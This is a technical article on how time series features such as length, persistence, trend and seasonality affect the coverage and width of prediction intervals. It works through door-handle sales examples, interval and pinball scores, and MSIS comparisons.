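# How the features of a time series affect prediction intervals, and how to use those features in interval forecasting

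## Prediction intervals and the features of a time series

A prediction interval is a range that should contain a future value with a stated probability. Forecasters use these intervals when forecasting time series, which are observations ordered in time, such as monthly sales or hourly electricity demand. A point forecast, which is a single number, does not show how wrong it may be. Whether prediction intervals contain future values as often as they should depends on the forecasting method and on features of the series, including its length, whether it has a trend or a seasonal pattern, and how strongly each value resembles the one before.

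A hypothetical manufacturer of door handles sells about 500 boxes a month, with no visible trend or season. At the end of December, its planner forecasts 500 boxes for January and every month after. That figure alone is not enough to decide how much to produce. Too much stock ties up money and too little loses sales, as Chatfield noted in *Prediction Intervals* (1998). So the planner adds a 95% prediction interval for each month, and the following November compares the intervals with actual sales.

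| Month | Horizon | 95% interval | Width | Actual sales | Inside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1 | 461–539 | 78 | 512 | yes |
| February | 2 | 456–544 | 88 | 478 | yes |
| March | 3 | 452–548 | 96 | 531 | yes |
| April | 4 | 448–552 | 104 | 560 | no |
| May | 5 | 445–555 | 110 | 541 | yes |
| June | 6 | 441–559 | 118 | 497 | yes |
| July | 7 | 438–562 | 124 | 455 | yes |
| August | 8 | 435–565 | 130 | 420 | no |
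| September | 9 | 432–568 | 136 | 470 | yes |
| October | 10 | 429–571 | 142 | 538 | yes |

The horizon is the number of steps between the forecast and the outcome. The width is the upper bound minus the lower bound, and here it grows with the horizon because errors build up over time. Nominal coverage is the stated probability that an interval will contain the outcome, here 95%. Empirical coverage is the share of outcomes that fell inside their intervals, here eight of ten, or 80%. The widths add up to 1,126 boxes, so the mean width is 112.6 boxes.

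This is under-coverage, meaning that empirical coverage is below nominal coverage (over-coverage is the opposite), but ten outcomes prove very little. If misses were independent, intervals with true 95% coverage would still miss two or more times out of ten in about 9% of cases. Misses from forecasts made on the same day are rarely independent, since a slump that begins in July usually lasts into August. This is why researchers measure coverage over hundreds or thousands of series.

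The 95% in the table applies to each month separately, so the planner should also not read it as the chance that all ten outcomes land inside their intervals. With independent errors, that chance is only about 60%. Chatfield makes the same point about monthly sales forecasts for a coming year, and notes that a joint statement about several months needs special techniques.

Forecasters can increase coverage simply by widening their intervals. An interval from 0 to 1,000 boxes would have contained every outcome in the table, but it would have been useless to the planner. Forecasters therefore consider both calibration, which is the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, and sharpness, which is how concentrated the forecast is and so how narrow its intervals are. Narrow intervals are an advantage only if they still achieve the stated coverage. Chatfield describes two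 models that fitted the same data plausibly, although one gave much wider intervals. The series then rose sharply and perhaps unforeseeably, and the wide intervals turned out to be the realistic ones.

Some older books call a prediction interval a "confidence interval", but that term usually refers to a range for a fixed, unknown quantity such as a long-run mean. Suppose 100 months of sales scatter independently around a constant mean with a standard deviation of 20 boxes. A 95% confidence interval for the mean extends about 3.9 boxes to either side of the sample average (1.96 × 20/√100). A 95% prediction interval for next month's sales extends about 39.4 boxes (1.96 × 20 × √(1 + 1/100)), because it allows for the month's random variation as well as the error in the estimated mean. With 10,000 months of data, the confidence interval would shrink to 0.4 boxes on each side, while the prediction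 interval would only narrow to 39.2.

The formal definition in Weisstein's MathWorld entry, *Prediction Interval*, requires the bounds to contain the future value with at least the stated probability for every value the model's parameters might take. Forecasters can't guarantee this for a real series because they don't know that the model is right.

### How the main methods produce an interval

Most prediction intervals are calculated as the point forecast plus or minus z times the standard deviation of the forecast error at that horizon, where z is 1.96 for 95% coverage and 1.28 for 80%. This formula assumes that the errors are normally distributed and that the forecast is not systematically too high or too low. The classical methods differ mainly in how the standard deviation grows with the horizon. Below, σ is the standard deviation of the error one step ahead and h is the horizon.

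The naive method repeats the last observation. It suits a random walk, in which each value equals the previous one plus a new random step. After h months, h steps have accumulated, so the error variance is hσ² and the interval widens with the square root of h. This square-root rule holds only for a random walk and can be badly wrong elsewhere, so Chatfield advises against using it for every method, which some writers have recommended.

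The seasonal naive method repeats the value from the same month a year earlier. Its error variance is σ² for the first twelve months of the forecast and rises by σ² every twelve months after that, so the interval widens once a year.

Exponential smoothing keeps a running estimate of the level of the series and moves it a fraction α of the way towards each new observation. It originally produced only point forecasts. Hyndman and colleagues gave it a full probability model in 2002, which is used to calculate the intervals, according to *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field by Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues. The family is now called ETS, for the error, trend and seasonality components that its members combine. For the simplest member, the variance of the forecast error h steps ahead is [1 + (h − 1)α²]σ². The door-handle intervals come from this formula with α = 0.5 and σ = 20. For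 October the standard deviation is 20 × √(1 + 9 × 0.25), or 36.1, and 1.96 times that is 71 boxes on each side. With α = 1 the method is the naive method. Members with a trend or a season have their own formulas. Where the seasonal swing scales with the level of the series, intervals tend to be wider near the seasonal peak, so they don't always widen steadily with the horizon.

ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) models express each value in terms of earlier values and earlier errors. The simplest case is the first-order autoregression, in which a value equals a constant plus φ times the previous value plus a new error with variance σ². One step ahead, the forecast misses by the new error alone. Two steps ahead, it misses by the second month's error plus φ times the first month's, so the variance is (1 + φ²)σ². If φ lies between −1 and 1, each further step adds a smaller term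 and the variance levels off at σ²/(1 − φ²). In an "integrated" model, which describes month-to-month changes instead of levels, errors accumulate and the interval widens without limit. In Chatfield's example of the two models, the choice between levels and changes explained why some intervals were wide and others narrow, and it mattered far more than any error in the estimated parameters.

The table shows the distance, in boxes, from the point forecast to either bound of a 95% interval. All the methods start from the same σ of 20 boxes to isolate the effect of the formulas, though in practice their errors would differ in size.

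| Method | 1 month | 4 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 39 | 78 | 136 | 192 |
| Seasonal naive | 39 | 39 | 39 | 55 |
| Exponential smoothing, α = 0.5 | 39 | 52 | 76 | 102 |
| First-order autoregression, φ = 0.5 | 39 | 45 | 45 | 45 |

The two methods were equally accurate one month ahead, but two years ahead the naive interval is more than four times as wide as the autoregressive one. The two intervals cannot both have the right coverage on the same series.

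The Theta method combines the most recent observations with a trend line. Hyndman and Billah showed in 2003 that its standard forecasts are those of simple exponential smoothing plus a constant drift. The drift is half the slope of a straight line fitted to the data, which is why the method is known for damping trends. Forecasters can therefore calculate the width of a prediction interval with the formula for simple exponential smoothing and place the interval around the forecast with drift.

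Other ways of computing intervals use the forecasting method's past errors instead of assuming a normal distribution. In the simplest version, the forecaster runs the method over old data, collects its errors at each horizon, and reads the bounds off their distribution. Williams and Goodman did this in 1971 for monthly counts of business telephone lines. They fitted the method to the early part of the data, forecast the later part, then moved the dividing line forward by one month and repeated the process. The errors resembled a skewed gamma distribution more than a normal one, so a symmetric formula would have misplaced the bounds. Bootstrapping, or resampling, draws past one-step errors at random, feeds them through the fitted model to simulate thousands of possible futures, and takes the 2.5% and 97.5% points of the simulated values at each horizon. Chatfield stresses that both approaches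 produce intervals that are too narrow when they use errors on the data that fitted the model, because these tend to be smaller than errors on new data.

Direct quantile regression forecasts the ends of the interval without using an error distribution. A quantile is the value below which an outcome falls with a given probability, and a 95% interval runs from the 2.5% quantile to the 97.5% quantile. The forecaster trains a model to output these two quantiles by minimising the pinball loss (also called the quantile loss), which penalises forecasts that are too low and too high at different rates. For the upper bound, the penalty for a forecast one box too low is 39 times the penalty for a forecast one box too high, which pushes the bound up to where only one outcome in forty should exceed it. *Foundation Models and Fine-Tuning* (Laglil, Pracca and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the usual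 way to train neural networks that forecast quantiles.

### Features: describing a series with numbers

To match these methods to series, we need a way to describe the series. A feature is a number computed from a series that captures one of its characteristics. Nearly any characteristic can be used, and no single set of features is best. Li, Li and Kang (2023), in *Forecasting large collections of time series*, give the mean as an example of a feature that is probably worthless for choosing a forecasting method. One reason is that the mean depends on the units. Sales of handles have a different mean when counted in boxes than when counted individually, but the forecasting problem is the same. For collections of unlike series, *GRATIS* (2019), a method by Kang, Hyndman and Li for generating artificial series, uses only features that do not depend on scale.

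Series length, the number of past observations, is the simplest feature, and it varies widely. The 2018 M4 forecasting competition included 100,000 series. Wang, Kang and colleagues (2019) report in *The uncertainty estimation of feature-based forecast combinations* that its yearly series had 13 to 835 observations and its monthly series had 42 to 2,794.

The first autocorrelation measures persistence, the resemblance between neighbouring values. Computing it means subtracting the mean from every observation, multiplying each deviation by the one before it, adding up the products, and dividing by the sum of the squared deviations. A value near 1 means that high months follow high months. The ten sales figures in the door-handle table give 0.47. *tsfeatures*, an R package that computes dozens of features, gives 0.95 for 144 monthly totals of airline passengers, a series often used in teaching.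 Much of this persistence comes from steady growth in air travel. The month-to-month changes in the same series have a first autocorrelation of only 0.30.

Strength of trend and strength of seasonality require a decomposition, which splits each observation into a smooth trend f, a repeating seasonal part s and a remainder e. A common procedure for this is STL. The package then compares variances:

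strength of trend = 1 − Var(e) / Var(f + e)

strength of seasonality = 1 − Var(e) / Var(s + e)

If the remainder has a variance of 4, and the trend and remainder together have a variance of 100, the strength of trend is 0.96. Negative values are set to 0. The airline series has a trend strength of 0.99 and a seasonal strength of 0.94.

A series can have a high "strength of trend" without growing steadily. Another of the package's example series records how many users a server connected to the internet in each of 100 minutes. It rises, falls back and rises again, yet it scores 0.985, almost as high as the airline series. The measure picks up any slow movement that stands out from the noise, including wandering that may soon reverse. The difference between steady growth and wandering has a large effect on intervals many steps ahead.

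The share of zeros is the number of zero observations divided by the length of the series. It is 0 for the airline series and 0.6 for the daily sales of a spare part that a shop sells on 40 days out of 100. Researchers call series with many zeros intermittent. A symmetric interval around average sales of half a unit a day would extend below zero, and Petropoulos and colleagues consider normal approximations particularly inappropriate for counts this low.

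Other features describe noise and change. Spectral entropy is low when a series has a strong signal relative to its noise and high when the series is hard to forecast. The Hurst exponent measures very long memory. Lumpiness is the variance of the variances computed within blocks of the series, and it shows whether some stretches are more volatile than others. Related statistics test whether large movements follow large movements. Measures of nonlinearity compare a curved model with a straight-line one, and measures of breaks include the largest jump in the mean between neighbouring stretches. *GIFT-Eval* (2024), a benchmark for general forecasting models, describes its data with features including trend, entropy, the Hurst exponent and lumpiness, and Wang and colleagues use a standard set of 42 features.

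These numbers depend on how the data are prepared. One of the package's statistics for changing variance is the share of variation in the squared series that its past values explain. For the airline data, this share is 0.92 in the original series but falls to 0.21 once the package removes the trend and autocorrelation, because most of the apparent volatility was growth. Two studies that report "changing variance" can therefore be measuring rather different things.

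### Which method, for which series, at what width

Grouping series by their features can reveal differences in coverage that don't show up in an average. Suppose a method produces 95% intervals for 1,000 short series and 1,000 long ones, with the same number of forecasts for each. If the intervals contain 91% of the outcomes for the short series and 99% for the long ones, overall coverage is exactly 95%, but coverage is too low for the short series and too high for the long ones. Coverage within a group of cases, such as short series, is called conditional coverage. A planner who has only short series needs to know the coverage for that group.

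A feature associated with wide intervals may simply mark series that are hard to predict. A series with random variation of 50 boxes a month requires intervals ten times as wide as one with variation of 5, and both sets of intervals can be perfectly calibrated. The feature points to a fault in the method only if coverage drifts away from 95% or another method achieves the same coverage with narrower intervals.

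Chatfield noted in 1998 that prediction intervals were too narrow on average, and asked for evidence on how the problem varied with the type of data. Two decades later, Wang and colleagues described the literature on time series features and forecast uncertainty as very limited. For a planner, their question is which methods produce nominal 95% intervals that actually contain 95% of outcomes for a given type of series, and how wide those intervals are.

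## An interval as part of a forecast distribution, and how it is scored

A probabilistic forecast describes the whole distribution of a future value. For sales, it gives the probability of any range, such as fewer than 450 boxes or between 480 and 520. A prediction interval reports only two points of that distribution, usually the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles for 95% coverage.

Very different distributions can share those two points, so a reader who sees only the interval cannot tell them apart. Suppose two planners both give 90 to 110 boxes as the 95% interval for sales of a new product. The first expects a normal distribution around 100 with a standard deviation of 5.1. The second knows that one large customer will either order or not, and expects sales near 93 or near 107 with equal probability, with a standard deviation of 1.8 around each figure. The first planner puts the chance of selling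 between 95 and 105 boxes at about 67%, and the second puts it at about 13%.

Reporting more quantiles describes more of the forecast distribution. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts of deaths and hospitalisations in the United States, asked its teams for a median and eleven intervals with nominal coverage from 10% to 98%, making 23 quantiles in all. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, explain that this format stores a distribution in reasonable detail even when nobody knows the range of outcomes in advance.

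### Central and shortest intervals

Different intervals from the same forecast distribution can have the same nominal coverage. A central, or equal-tailed, interval leaves the same probability on each side. A shortest interval is the narrowest range that has the required coverage. The two coincide for a symmetric distribution with a single peak, such as the normal, but they can differ a lot when the distribution is skewed. In an exponential distribution, for example, values become less likely as they get larger. If the mean is 100, the central 95% interval runs from 2.5 to 369, while the shortest runs from 0 to 300 and leaves the whole 5% above it.

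A shortest interval may not stay shortest when its bounds are transformed, as Askanazi, Diebold and colleagues (2018) point out in *On the Comparison of Interval Forecasts*. This matters because many forecasters model the logarithm of sales and convert the bounds back to boxes at the end. A central interval stays central after this conversion, because the 2.5% quantile of log sales converts into the 2.5% quantile of sales. Shortest intervals are also much harder to score.

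### Pinball loss and the interval score

The pinball loss scores a single quantile forecast. For a quantile at level τ, a forecast q and an outcome y, it is

pinball loss = τ × (y − q) if the outcome is at or above the forecast

pinball loss = (1 − τ) × (q − y) if the outcome is below the forecast

The interval score judges both bounds together. For a central interval from l to u with nominal coverage 1 − α, it is

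interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from the outcome to the nearer bound, if the outcome is outside)

Lower is better for both. A 95% interval has α = 0.05, so each box by which the outcome misses the interval adds 40 points to the score. For an 80% interval, each box adds 10 points.

The interval score equals 2/α times the sum of the pinball losses for the two bounds. Checking the three possible positions of the outcome in turn shows why.

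If the outcome y lies inside the interval, the loss is (α/2)(y − l) for the lower bound l and (α/2)(u − y) for the upper bound u. These losses sum to (α/2)(u − l), and multiplying by 2/α gives the width of the interval, u − l.

If the outcome lies above the interval, the loss for the lower bound is still (α/2)(y − l), and the loss for the upper bound is (1 − α/2)(y − u). Their sum is (α/2)(u − l) + (y − u). Multiplying by 2/α gives the width plus (2/α)(y − u), which is the interval score in this case.

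If the outcome y lies below the interval, the loss is (1 − α/2)(l − y) for the lower endpoint and (α/2)(u − y) for the upper endpoint. These add up to (α/2)(u − l) + (l − y), and multiplying by 2/α gives the width plus (2/α)(l − y).

For the interval from 90 to 110 and an outcome of 112, the interval score is 20 + 40 × 2 = 100. The pinball losses are 0.025 × 22 = 0.55 for the lower bound and 0.975 × 2 = 1.95 for the upper one. Their sum is 2.5, and 40 × 2.5 is again 100. (Bracher and colleagues define their quantile score as twice the pinball loss, so their version of the identity has 1/α in place of 2/α.)

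A score is proper if forecasters get the best expected result by reporting what they really believe. A small change to one bound shows why the interval score is proper. Suppose the planner raises the upper bound of a 95% interval by one box. The extra width always adds 1 point to the score, while the penalty for each outcome above the bound falls by 40 points. The change improves the average score if more than one outcome in 40 lies above the bound, and worsens it if fewer do. The best upper bound is therefore the point that outcomes exceed 2.5% of the time, which is the true 97.5% quantile. The same reasoning puts the lower bound at the 2.5% quantile.

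The table applies the score to the door-handle sales one month ahead, assuming normal errors with a standard deviation of 20 boxes.

| 95% interval | Coverage | Width | Expected penalty | Expected interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the correct width | 67% | 39.2 | 138.5 | 177.7 |
| Correct width | 95% | 78.4 | 15.1 | 93.5 |
| Twice the correct width | 99.99% | 156.8 | 0.0 | 156.8 |

Halving or doubling the width of the correct interval makes the expected score much worse, and halving does more harm than doubling. Even the correct interval has an expected penalty, since one outcome in twenty falls outside it.

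Other formulas also reward the true quantiles. *Scoring Interval Forecasts* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2020) shows that, within the general family of such formulas, only the interval score, apart from trivial rescaling, treats misses above and below alike and stays the same when a constant is added to the outcome and both bounds.

Counts can have several correct intervals. In an example from Brehmer and Gneiting, a count takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of 10%, 40%, 40% and 10%. The 10% quantile can then be 0 or 1, and the 90% quantile can be 2 or 3, which gives four valid central 80% intervals. Their coverage ranges from 80% (1 to 2) to 100% (0 to 3), but all four have an expected interval score of 3. So on series with many zeros, over-coverage is not necessarily a fault, and a test for exact coverage can reject a perfect forecast. It is still valid to compare methods by a proper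 score.

### Coverage overall and coverage within groups

It is easy to reach the target coverage with useless intervals. For example, a forecaster with 100 series would get exactly 95% coverage by giving 95 of them an interval from zero to a billion and the other five an interval that no outcome could fall into.

Honest forecasters can have a milder version of the same problem. Suppose half of a company's series are calm, with normal errors that have a standard deviation of 10 boxes, and half are volatile, with a standard deviation of 30. One forecaster ignores the difference and extends every interval 49.3 boxes to either side of the point forecast. Another sets a separate width for each group.

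| Method | Group | Width | Coverage | Expected interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One width for all | Calm | 98.7 | 100% | 98.7 |
| One width for all | Volatile | 98.7 | 90% | 148.8 |
| Width fitted to the group | Calm | 39.2 | 95% | 46.8 |
| Width fitted to the group | Volatile | 117.6 | 95% | 140.3 |

Pooled over all series, both forecasters' intervals cover 95% of outcomes. But the first forecaster's intervals miss twice as often as intended on the volatile series and are two and a half times too wide on the calm ones. This difference shows up in the average interval score, which is 123.8 for the first forecaster and 93.5 for the second (lower is better).

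The two groups could also be calm and volatile periods of a single series. *Evaluating interval forecasts* (Christoffersen, 1998) criticised most of the earlier literature for testing only overall coverage and for assuming a constant error variance even when the data clearly contradicted it. Its stricter standard for one-step-ahead forecasts requires each outcome to have the stated chance of falling inside the interval, independently of earlier hits and misses. Forecasts whose misses cluster in volatile months fail this standard even if the total number of misses is right.

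Errors can also cancel between horizons. If 95% intervals have 100% coverage one month ahead and 90% a year ahead, the pooled error is zero, but the average error across the two horizons is five percentage points. Splitting the data can reveal such errors, but it can never make the average error smaller than the pooled one. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) extends this result to groups of forecasts with similar predicted values. In one of its examples, Moirai-Small, a pretrained forecasting model, looked well calibrated on average on hourly air-pollution data. But when it predicted pollution peaks, 27% of outcomes fell below its 10% quantile. Errors in the opposite direction at low predictions hid the problem.

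### Averaging scores over many series

The interval score is in the units of the series, so a simple average over thousands of series would mostly reflect those with the largest numbers. The mean scaled interval score (MSIS) divides by the typical past change of each series:

MSIS = (1/h) Σ interval scoreₜ ÷ (1/(n − m)) Σ |Yₜ − Yₜ₋ₘ|

The first sum runs over the h forecast steps and the second over the n past observations, starting at m + 1. The seasonal period m is 1 for yearly data and 12 for monthly data, so each month is compared with the same month a year earlier. Wang and colleagues say the denominator is meant to make the score less dependent on scale.

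The scaled pinball loss does the same for one quantile:

scaled pinball loss at level τ = (1/h) Σ pinball lossₜ(τ) ÷ (1/(n − 1)) Σ |Yₜ − Yₜ₋₁|

The M5 competition on retail sales used the scaled pinball loss for the median and four central intervals, according to course slides from HKUST, a university in Hong Kong. Its ranking measure, the weighted scaled pinball loss (WSPL), averages this loss over quantile levels and series with weights that the organisers chose. When m is 1 and both scores use the same past data, the earlier identity carries over, so the MSIS of a 95% interval is 40 times the sum of the scaled pinball losses at 2.5% and 97.5%.

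The absolute coverage difference (ACD) ignores width altogether:

ACD = |empirical coverage − nominal coverage|

According to MOFC's page *M4 competition*, the M4 organisers judged intervals by MSIS and also reported the ACD. For 95% intervals, coverage of 93% or 97% gives an ACD of 0.02, so the ACD does not show whether intervals are too narrow or too wide. It also does not reflect errors that cancel out when coverage is pooled.

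MSIS removes the units, but it does not make different kinds of series comparable. An example is white noise, which varies independently around a constant mean with standard deviation σ, and a random walk whose steps also have standard deviation σ. The forecaster knows both models exactly and gives perfect 95% intervals, m is 1, and the past data are long enough for the average size of past changes to be close to its expected value.

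For normal errors, the expected interval score of a perfect 95% interval is 4.68 times the standard deviation of the forecast error, or 93.5 in the door-handle table, where the standard deviation was 20. For white noise, this standard deviation, σ, is the same at every horizon, so the average score is 4.68σ. The mean absolute change between neighbouring values is 2σ/√π, or 1.13σ, a result that Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2019) use to analyse accuracy measures in *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition*. Dividing the average score by this change gives an expected MSIS of about 4.1.

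For the random walk, the standard deviation of the forecast error grows with the square root of the horizon. The square roots of 1 to 6 average 1.81, so the average score over six steps is 4.68 × 1.81σ, or 8.44σ. The typical past change is the average size of a single step, √(2/π)σ, or 0.80σ. Dividing the average score by this change gives an expected MSIS of about 10.6.

Both sets of intervals have exactly 95% coverage, and nobody could improve either. Yet the random walk's MSIS is more than two and a half times that of white noise. Uncertainty building up over the horizon contributes a factor of 1.81, and the smaller denominator contributes a factor of 1.41. Over eighteen steps, the random walk's MSIS would reach 17.2, while white noise's would stay at 4.1.

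A steady trend has the opposite effect. If white noise is added to a known straight line that climbs by 5σ per step, the uncertainty about the future is unchanged, but the typical past change rises to about 5σ. This larger past change alone lowers the expected MSIS to 0.94.

Results on real series show gaps of a similar size. Castle and colleagues improved their method after the M4 competition. The improved version's MSIS was 25.8 on yearly series, 8.1 on monthly and 5.9 on hourly, although average coverage was within one percentage point of 95% for all three. These groups also differ in horizon and seasonal period, so persistence is only part of the explanation. A high MSIS for a type of series does not show that its intervals are badly calibrated. Comparing two methods on the same series is safer, because the denominator is the same for both.

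### Can intervals be ranked without the full distribution?

Askanazi and colleagues doubt that this is possible in general. They imagine a researcher who receives two long sets of 95% intervals and the outcomes, but does not know whether the forecasters were aiming for central intervals, shortest intervals or something else. If both sets have correct coverage and their misses are independent, the usual advice is to prefer the set with shorter intervals. If coverage is incorrect, the researcher has to decide how much extra width to accept for a percentage point of coverage. Askanazi and colleagues call this problem "perhaps unsolvable".

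They object that the interval score penalises forecasters who aim for an interval other than the central one. Their example uses a skewed distribution between 0 and 1 and a nominal coverage of 75%. The shortest interval has the correct coverage, a width of 0.13 and an expected score of 0.29. They compare it with a central interval whose bounds are both slightly too high. This interval is wider, at 0.19, and covers only 70% of outcomes, but it has a better (lower) expected score of 0.26.

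Scoring width and coverage directly can favour a worthless interval over the correct one when uncertainty is greatest, a problem Askanazi and colleagues call Casella's paradox. Suppose a score adds 0.01 points per box of width and subtracts 1 point for each outcome inside the interval, with lower totals better. On the calm series above, the correct interval averages 0.39 − 0.95 = −0.56. On the volatile series it averages 1.18 − 0.95 = 0.23, which is worse than the 0 points for an interval of no width. Changing the penalty on width would help here, but the right penalty depends on how noisy the series is, which the researcher does not know. Askanazi and colleagues conclude that forecasters might do better to drop intervals and publish full distributions, which existing proper scores can rank.

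Brehmer and Gneiting later proved that, for shortest intervals, no score can reliably reward the correct interval across broad, practically relevant classes of distributions. The proof does not cover every class, and the case of mixtures of normal distributions remains open. They see no such obstacle for central intervals and support using the interval score in forecasting competitions. The two papers agree on most of the mathematics and differ largely over what the researcher knows. An organiser can resolve this disagreement by asking for the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles from the start, although on skewed series the resulting intervals will be somewhat wider than the shortest ones.

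Full distributions carry more information than intervals, and Brehmer and Gneiting also call them the gold standard, but different scores can rank the same distributions differently. Bracher and colleagues compare two forecasts of a count that turns out to be 190. One has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 31, and the other a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 27. The first forecast does better on the logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability given to the actual outcome, because its upper tail is heavier. The second does better on a weighted average of interval scores because its quantiles lie closer to 190. If the count were hospital beds, a hospital preparing for the 95% quantile would have had 118 beds ready under the first forecast and 128 under the second. Bracher and colleagues argue that the second forecast could be considered more useful to a hospital, although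 the logarithmic score may suit users for whom a single badly misguided forecast would do serious harm.

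## Why a series' features change the coverage of its intervals: the theory

*Prediction intervals too narrow* (2014), a post on the statistician Rob Hyndman's blog Hyndsight, lists four sources of uncertainty in a forecast: future random errors, the parameter estimates, the choice of model, and the chance that the process behind the data will change. Formulas for prediction intervals generally account for only the first.

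For the door-handle planner, the random errors are monthly ups and downs with a standard deviation of 20 boxes. The planner's intervals don't allow for the possibility that the estimate of α is wrong and its true value is 0.3, that exponential smoothing is the wrong model, or that a large customer will leave in spring. Chatfield (1993), in *Calculating Interval Forecasts*, a review of the methods then available, also blamed errors that are not normally distributed and, where a forecast depends on other variables, the need to forecast those variables too.

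Ignoring the uncertainty in estimated parameters often affects coverage less than the other omissions do. The effect shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the length of the series. Chatfield thinks it could be non-trivial below about 50 observations, especially for models with many parameters and at long horizons.

A wrong model can reduce coverage far more. Chatfield describes Draper's analysis of ten econometric models that forecast the 1990 oil price from data up to 1980. None of their intervals contained the actual price. Draper attributed only about 20% of the forecast variance to uncertainty about the future within the selected model, which is normally the only part that forecasters count. An interval based on that 20% is 45% as wide as it should be. With normal errors, its coverage would be about 62% instead of 95%.

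Choosing the model that fits best adds to the problem, because that model partly fits the noise. Faraway and Chatfield fitted neural networks to the airline series and found that one-step errors on new data typically had about twice the standard deviation of errors on the fitted data. The ratio was larger for networks with more parameters. Intervals based on the fitted errors would be about half as wide as they should be, with coverage of about 67%.

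These omissions make intervals too narrow, but a wrong model can also make them too wide. The features of a series help predict which will happen.

### Short series

Suppose a planner has only ten months of sales, which vary independently around a constant mean. The planner calculates the sample mean and standard deviation s, and gives the sample mean plus or minus 1.96s as a 95% interval.

The difference between next month's sales and the sample mean has variance σ²(1 + 1/10), where the 1/10 comes from the error in the sample mean. Divided by s√1.1, this difference follows a t distribution with nine degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than the normal distribution because s is also an estimate. The interval contains next month's sales if this ratio is within 1.96/√1.1, or 1.87, of zero, which happens with probability 90.6%.

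| Months of data | Coverage of mean ± 1.96s |
|---|---|
| 10 | 90.6% |
| 20 | 92.9% |
| 50 | 94.2% |
| 100 | 94.6% |

If the standard deviation σ were known, coverage with ten months of data would be 93.8%, so most of the shortfall comes from estimating σ. Replacing 1.96 with 2.37 restores coverage to 95% and makes the interval 21% wider. This exact correction is available only because the model is so simple.

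The 90.6% is an average over all the samples the planner might have drawn. If σ is 20 boxes, s lies between 11 and 29 in 95% of samples of ten. One planner's interval could therefore extend 21 boxes on each side and another's 57, although their sales are equally uncertain.

### Persistence

Persistence determines how errors build up over the horizon. In an ARIMA model, the forecast error h steps ahead is a weighted sum of h one-step errors. Its variance, as given by Hitchcock, in *STAT 520*, a set of course slides, is

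σ² × (1 + ψ₁² + ψ₂² + … + ψ²ₕ₋₁)

where ψⱼ is the share of an error that still affects the series j steps later. Three of the models introduced earlier differ only in these shares. For simple exponential smoothing, every past error keeps the weight α, as the moving-average form in SAS's *Forecasting Process Details* shows.

| Model | Share remaining after j steps | Variance h steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
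| First-order autoregression | φʲ | σ²(1 − φ²ʰ)/(1 − φ²) |
| Random walk | 1 | hσ² |
| Simple exponential smoothing | α | [1 + (h − 1)α²]σ² |

A small error in estimating persistence therefore has little effect on the interval one month ahead but a large effect a year ahead. Suppose sales follow a first-order autoregression with φ = 0.95 and σ = 20, but the fitted coefficient is 0.8. The last observation equals the mean, so the point forecast is right. Twelve months ahead, the true variance is 7.26σ², but the formula with the fitted coefficient gives 2.76σ². The planner's 95% interval extends 65 boxes on each side of the forecast instead of 106, so its coverage is only 77%. Coverage is still 95% one month ahead, but falls to 71% two years ahead.

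If the last observation is instead above the mean by one standard deviation of the series, the point forecast is also wrong, because the fitted model returns to the mean too quickly. Coverage at twelve months then falls to 70%.

Estimates tend to err in this direction because the sample mean of a persistent series follows its slow wandering, so the series appears to return to its mean faster than it does. By a standard approximation, the fitted coefficient is too low by (1 + 3φ)/n on average. For φ = 0.95 and n = 30 observations, the average estimate is about 0.82. Intervals for short, persistent series are therefore likely to under-cover, and more so at longer horizons, even when the forecaster has chosen the right type of model.

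### Trends and differencing

A straight-line trend adds another estimate, the slope, and any error in it grows with every step. In a random walk with drift, the series changes by a constant amount plus a random error each month. If the forecaster estimates the drift from n past changes, the variance h steps ahead is

hσ² + h²σ²/n

The first term is the usual random-walk variance. The second comes from estimating the drift and grows with the square of the horizon. Hyndman's post illustrates the difference with 50 simulated observations and a horizon of 40. Including the second term makes the interval 1% wider at the first step and 35% wider at the last. By this formula, an interval without the second term would have coverage of about 85% at step 40 if σ were known.

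A larger error can come from differencing, which means modelling the changes in a series instead of its levels. Differencing suits a series with a unit root, in which shocks never fade, as in a random walk. If a differenced series instead returns to a mean, its interval keeps widening with the horizon when it should level off. For an autoregression with φ = 0.85, a random-walk interval is 4% too wide one step ahead, 77% too wide at ten steps and more than two and a half times too wide at 24. At ten steps, the nominal 95% random-walk intervals cover about 99% of outcomes, even though the random-walk point forecasts are less accurate than those of the correct model.

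Missing a real unit root has the opposite effect and makes the intervals too narrow. If a forecaster fits an autoregression with φ = 0.9 to a random walk, the calculated variance levels off at 5.3σ² while the true variance keeps rising. If the last observed value equals the fitted mean, a nominal 95% interval covers 82% of outcomes ten steps ahead and 64% at 24 steps. Lee and Scholtes (2013), in *Empirical Prediction Intervals Revisited*, found errors in both directions in simulations of such cases.

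The two kinds of series are hard to tell apart. Lee and Scholtes simulated series of 120 observations with φ = 0.85 and applied the Dickey-Fuller test, a common test for unit roots. In about 70% of cases, the test failed to reject a unit root even though the series did not have one. The strength-of-trend feature does not reliably distinguish the two kinds either, since it can be high for both steady growth and wandering.

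Adding a trend that the series does not have can also make intervals too narrow. R-bloggers' *How confident are you?* (2019) explains that the extra component fits some of the noise, so the remaining errors look smaller than they should.

### Seasonality

With three years of monthly data, each month's seasonal level is estimated from only three observations. If a planner forecasts each month's sales as the average for the same month in the last three years, the forecast error has variance σ²(1 + 1/3).

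The planner uses the 36 deviations from these averages to estimate σ. If the planner divides the sum of squares by 24, to allow for the twelve averages, a nominal 95% interval has coverage of about 90%. If the planner divides by 36, as maximum likelihood does, coverage is about 82%. With ten years of data and the same allowance for the averages, it would be 93.6%. The number of complete cycles can therefore matter more than the number of observations.

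A seasonal pattern that changes from year to year lowers coverage further if the model treats it as fixed. For example, if each month's level shifts randomly each year with a standard deviation of 10 boxes, the monthly noise has a standard deviation of 20, and the planner averages five years of data, coverage is about 90% in the first year of the forecast and about 81% in the fifth. A model that lets the pattern change gives wider intervals further ahead.

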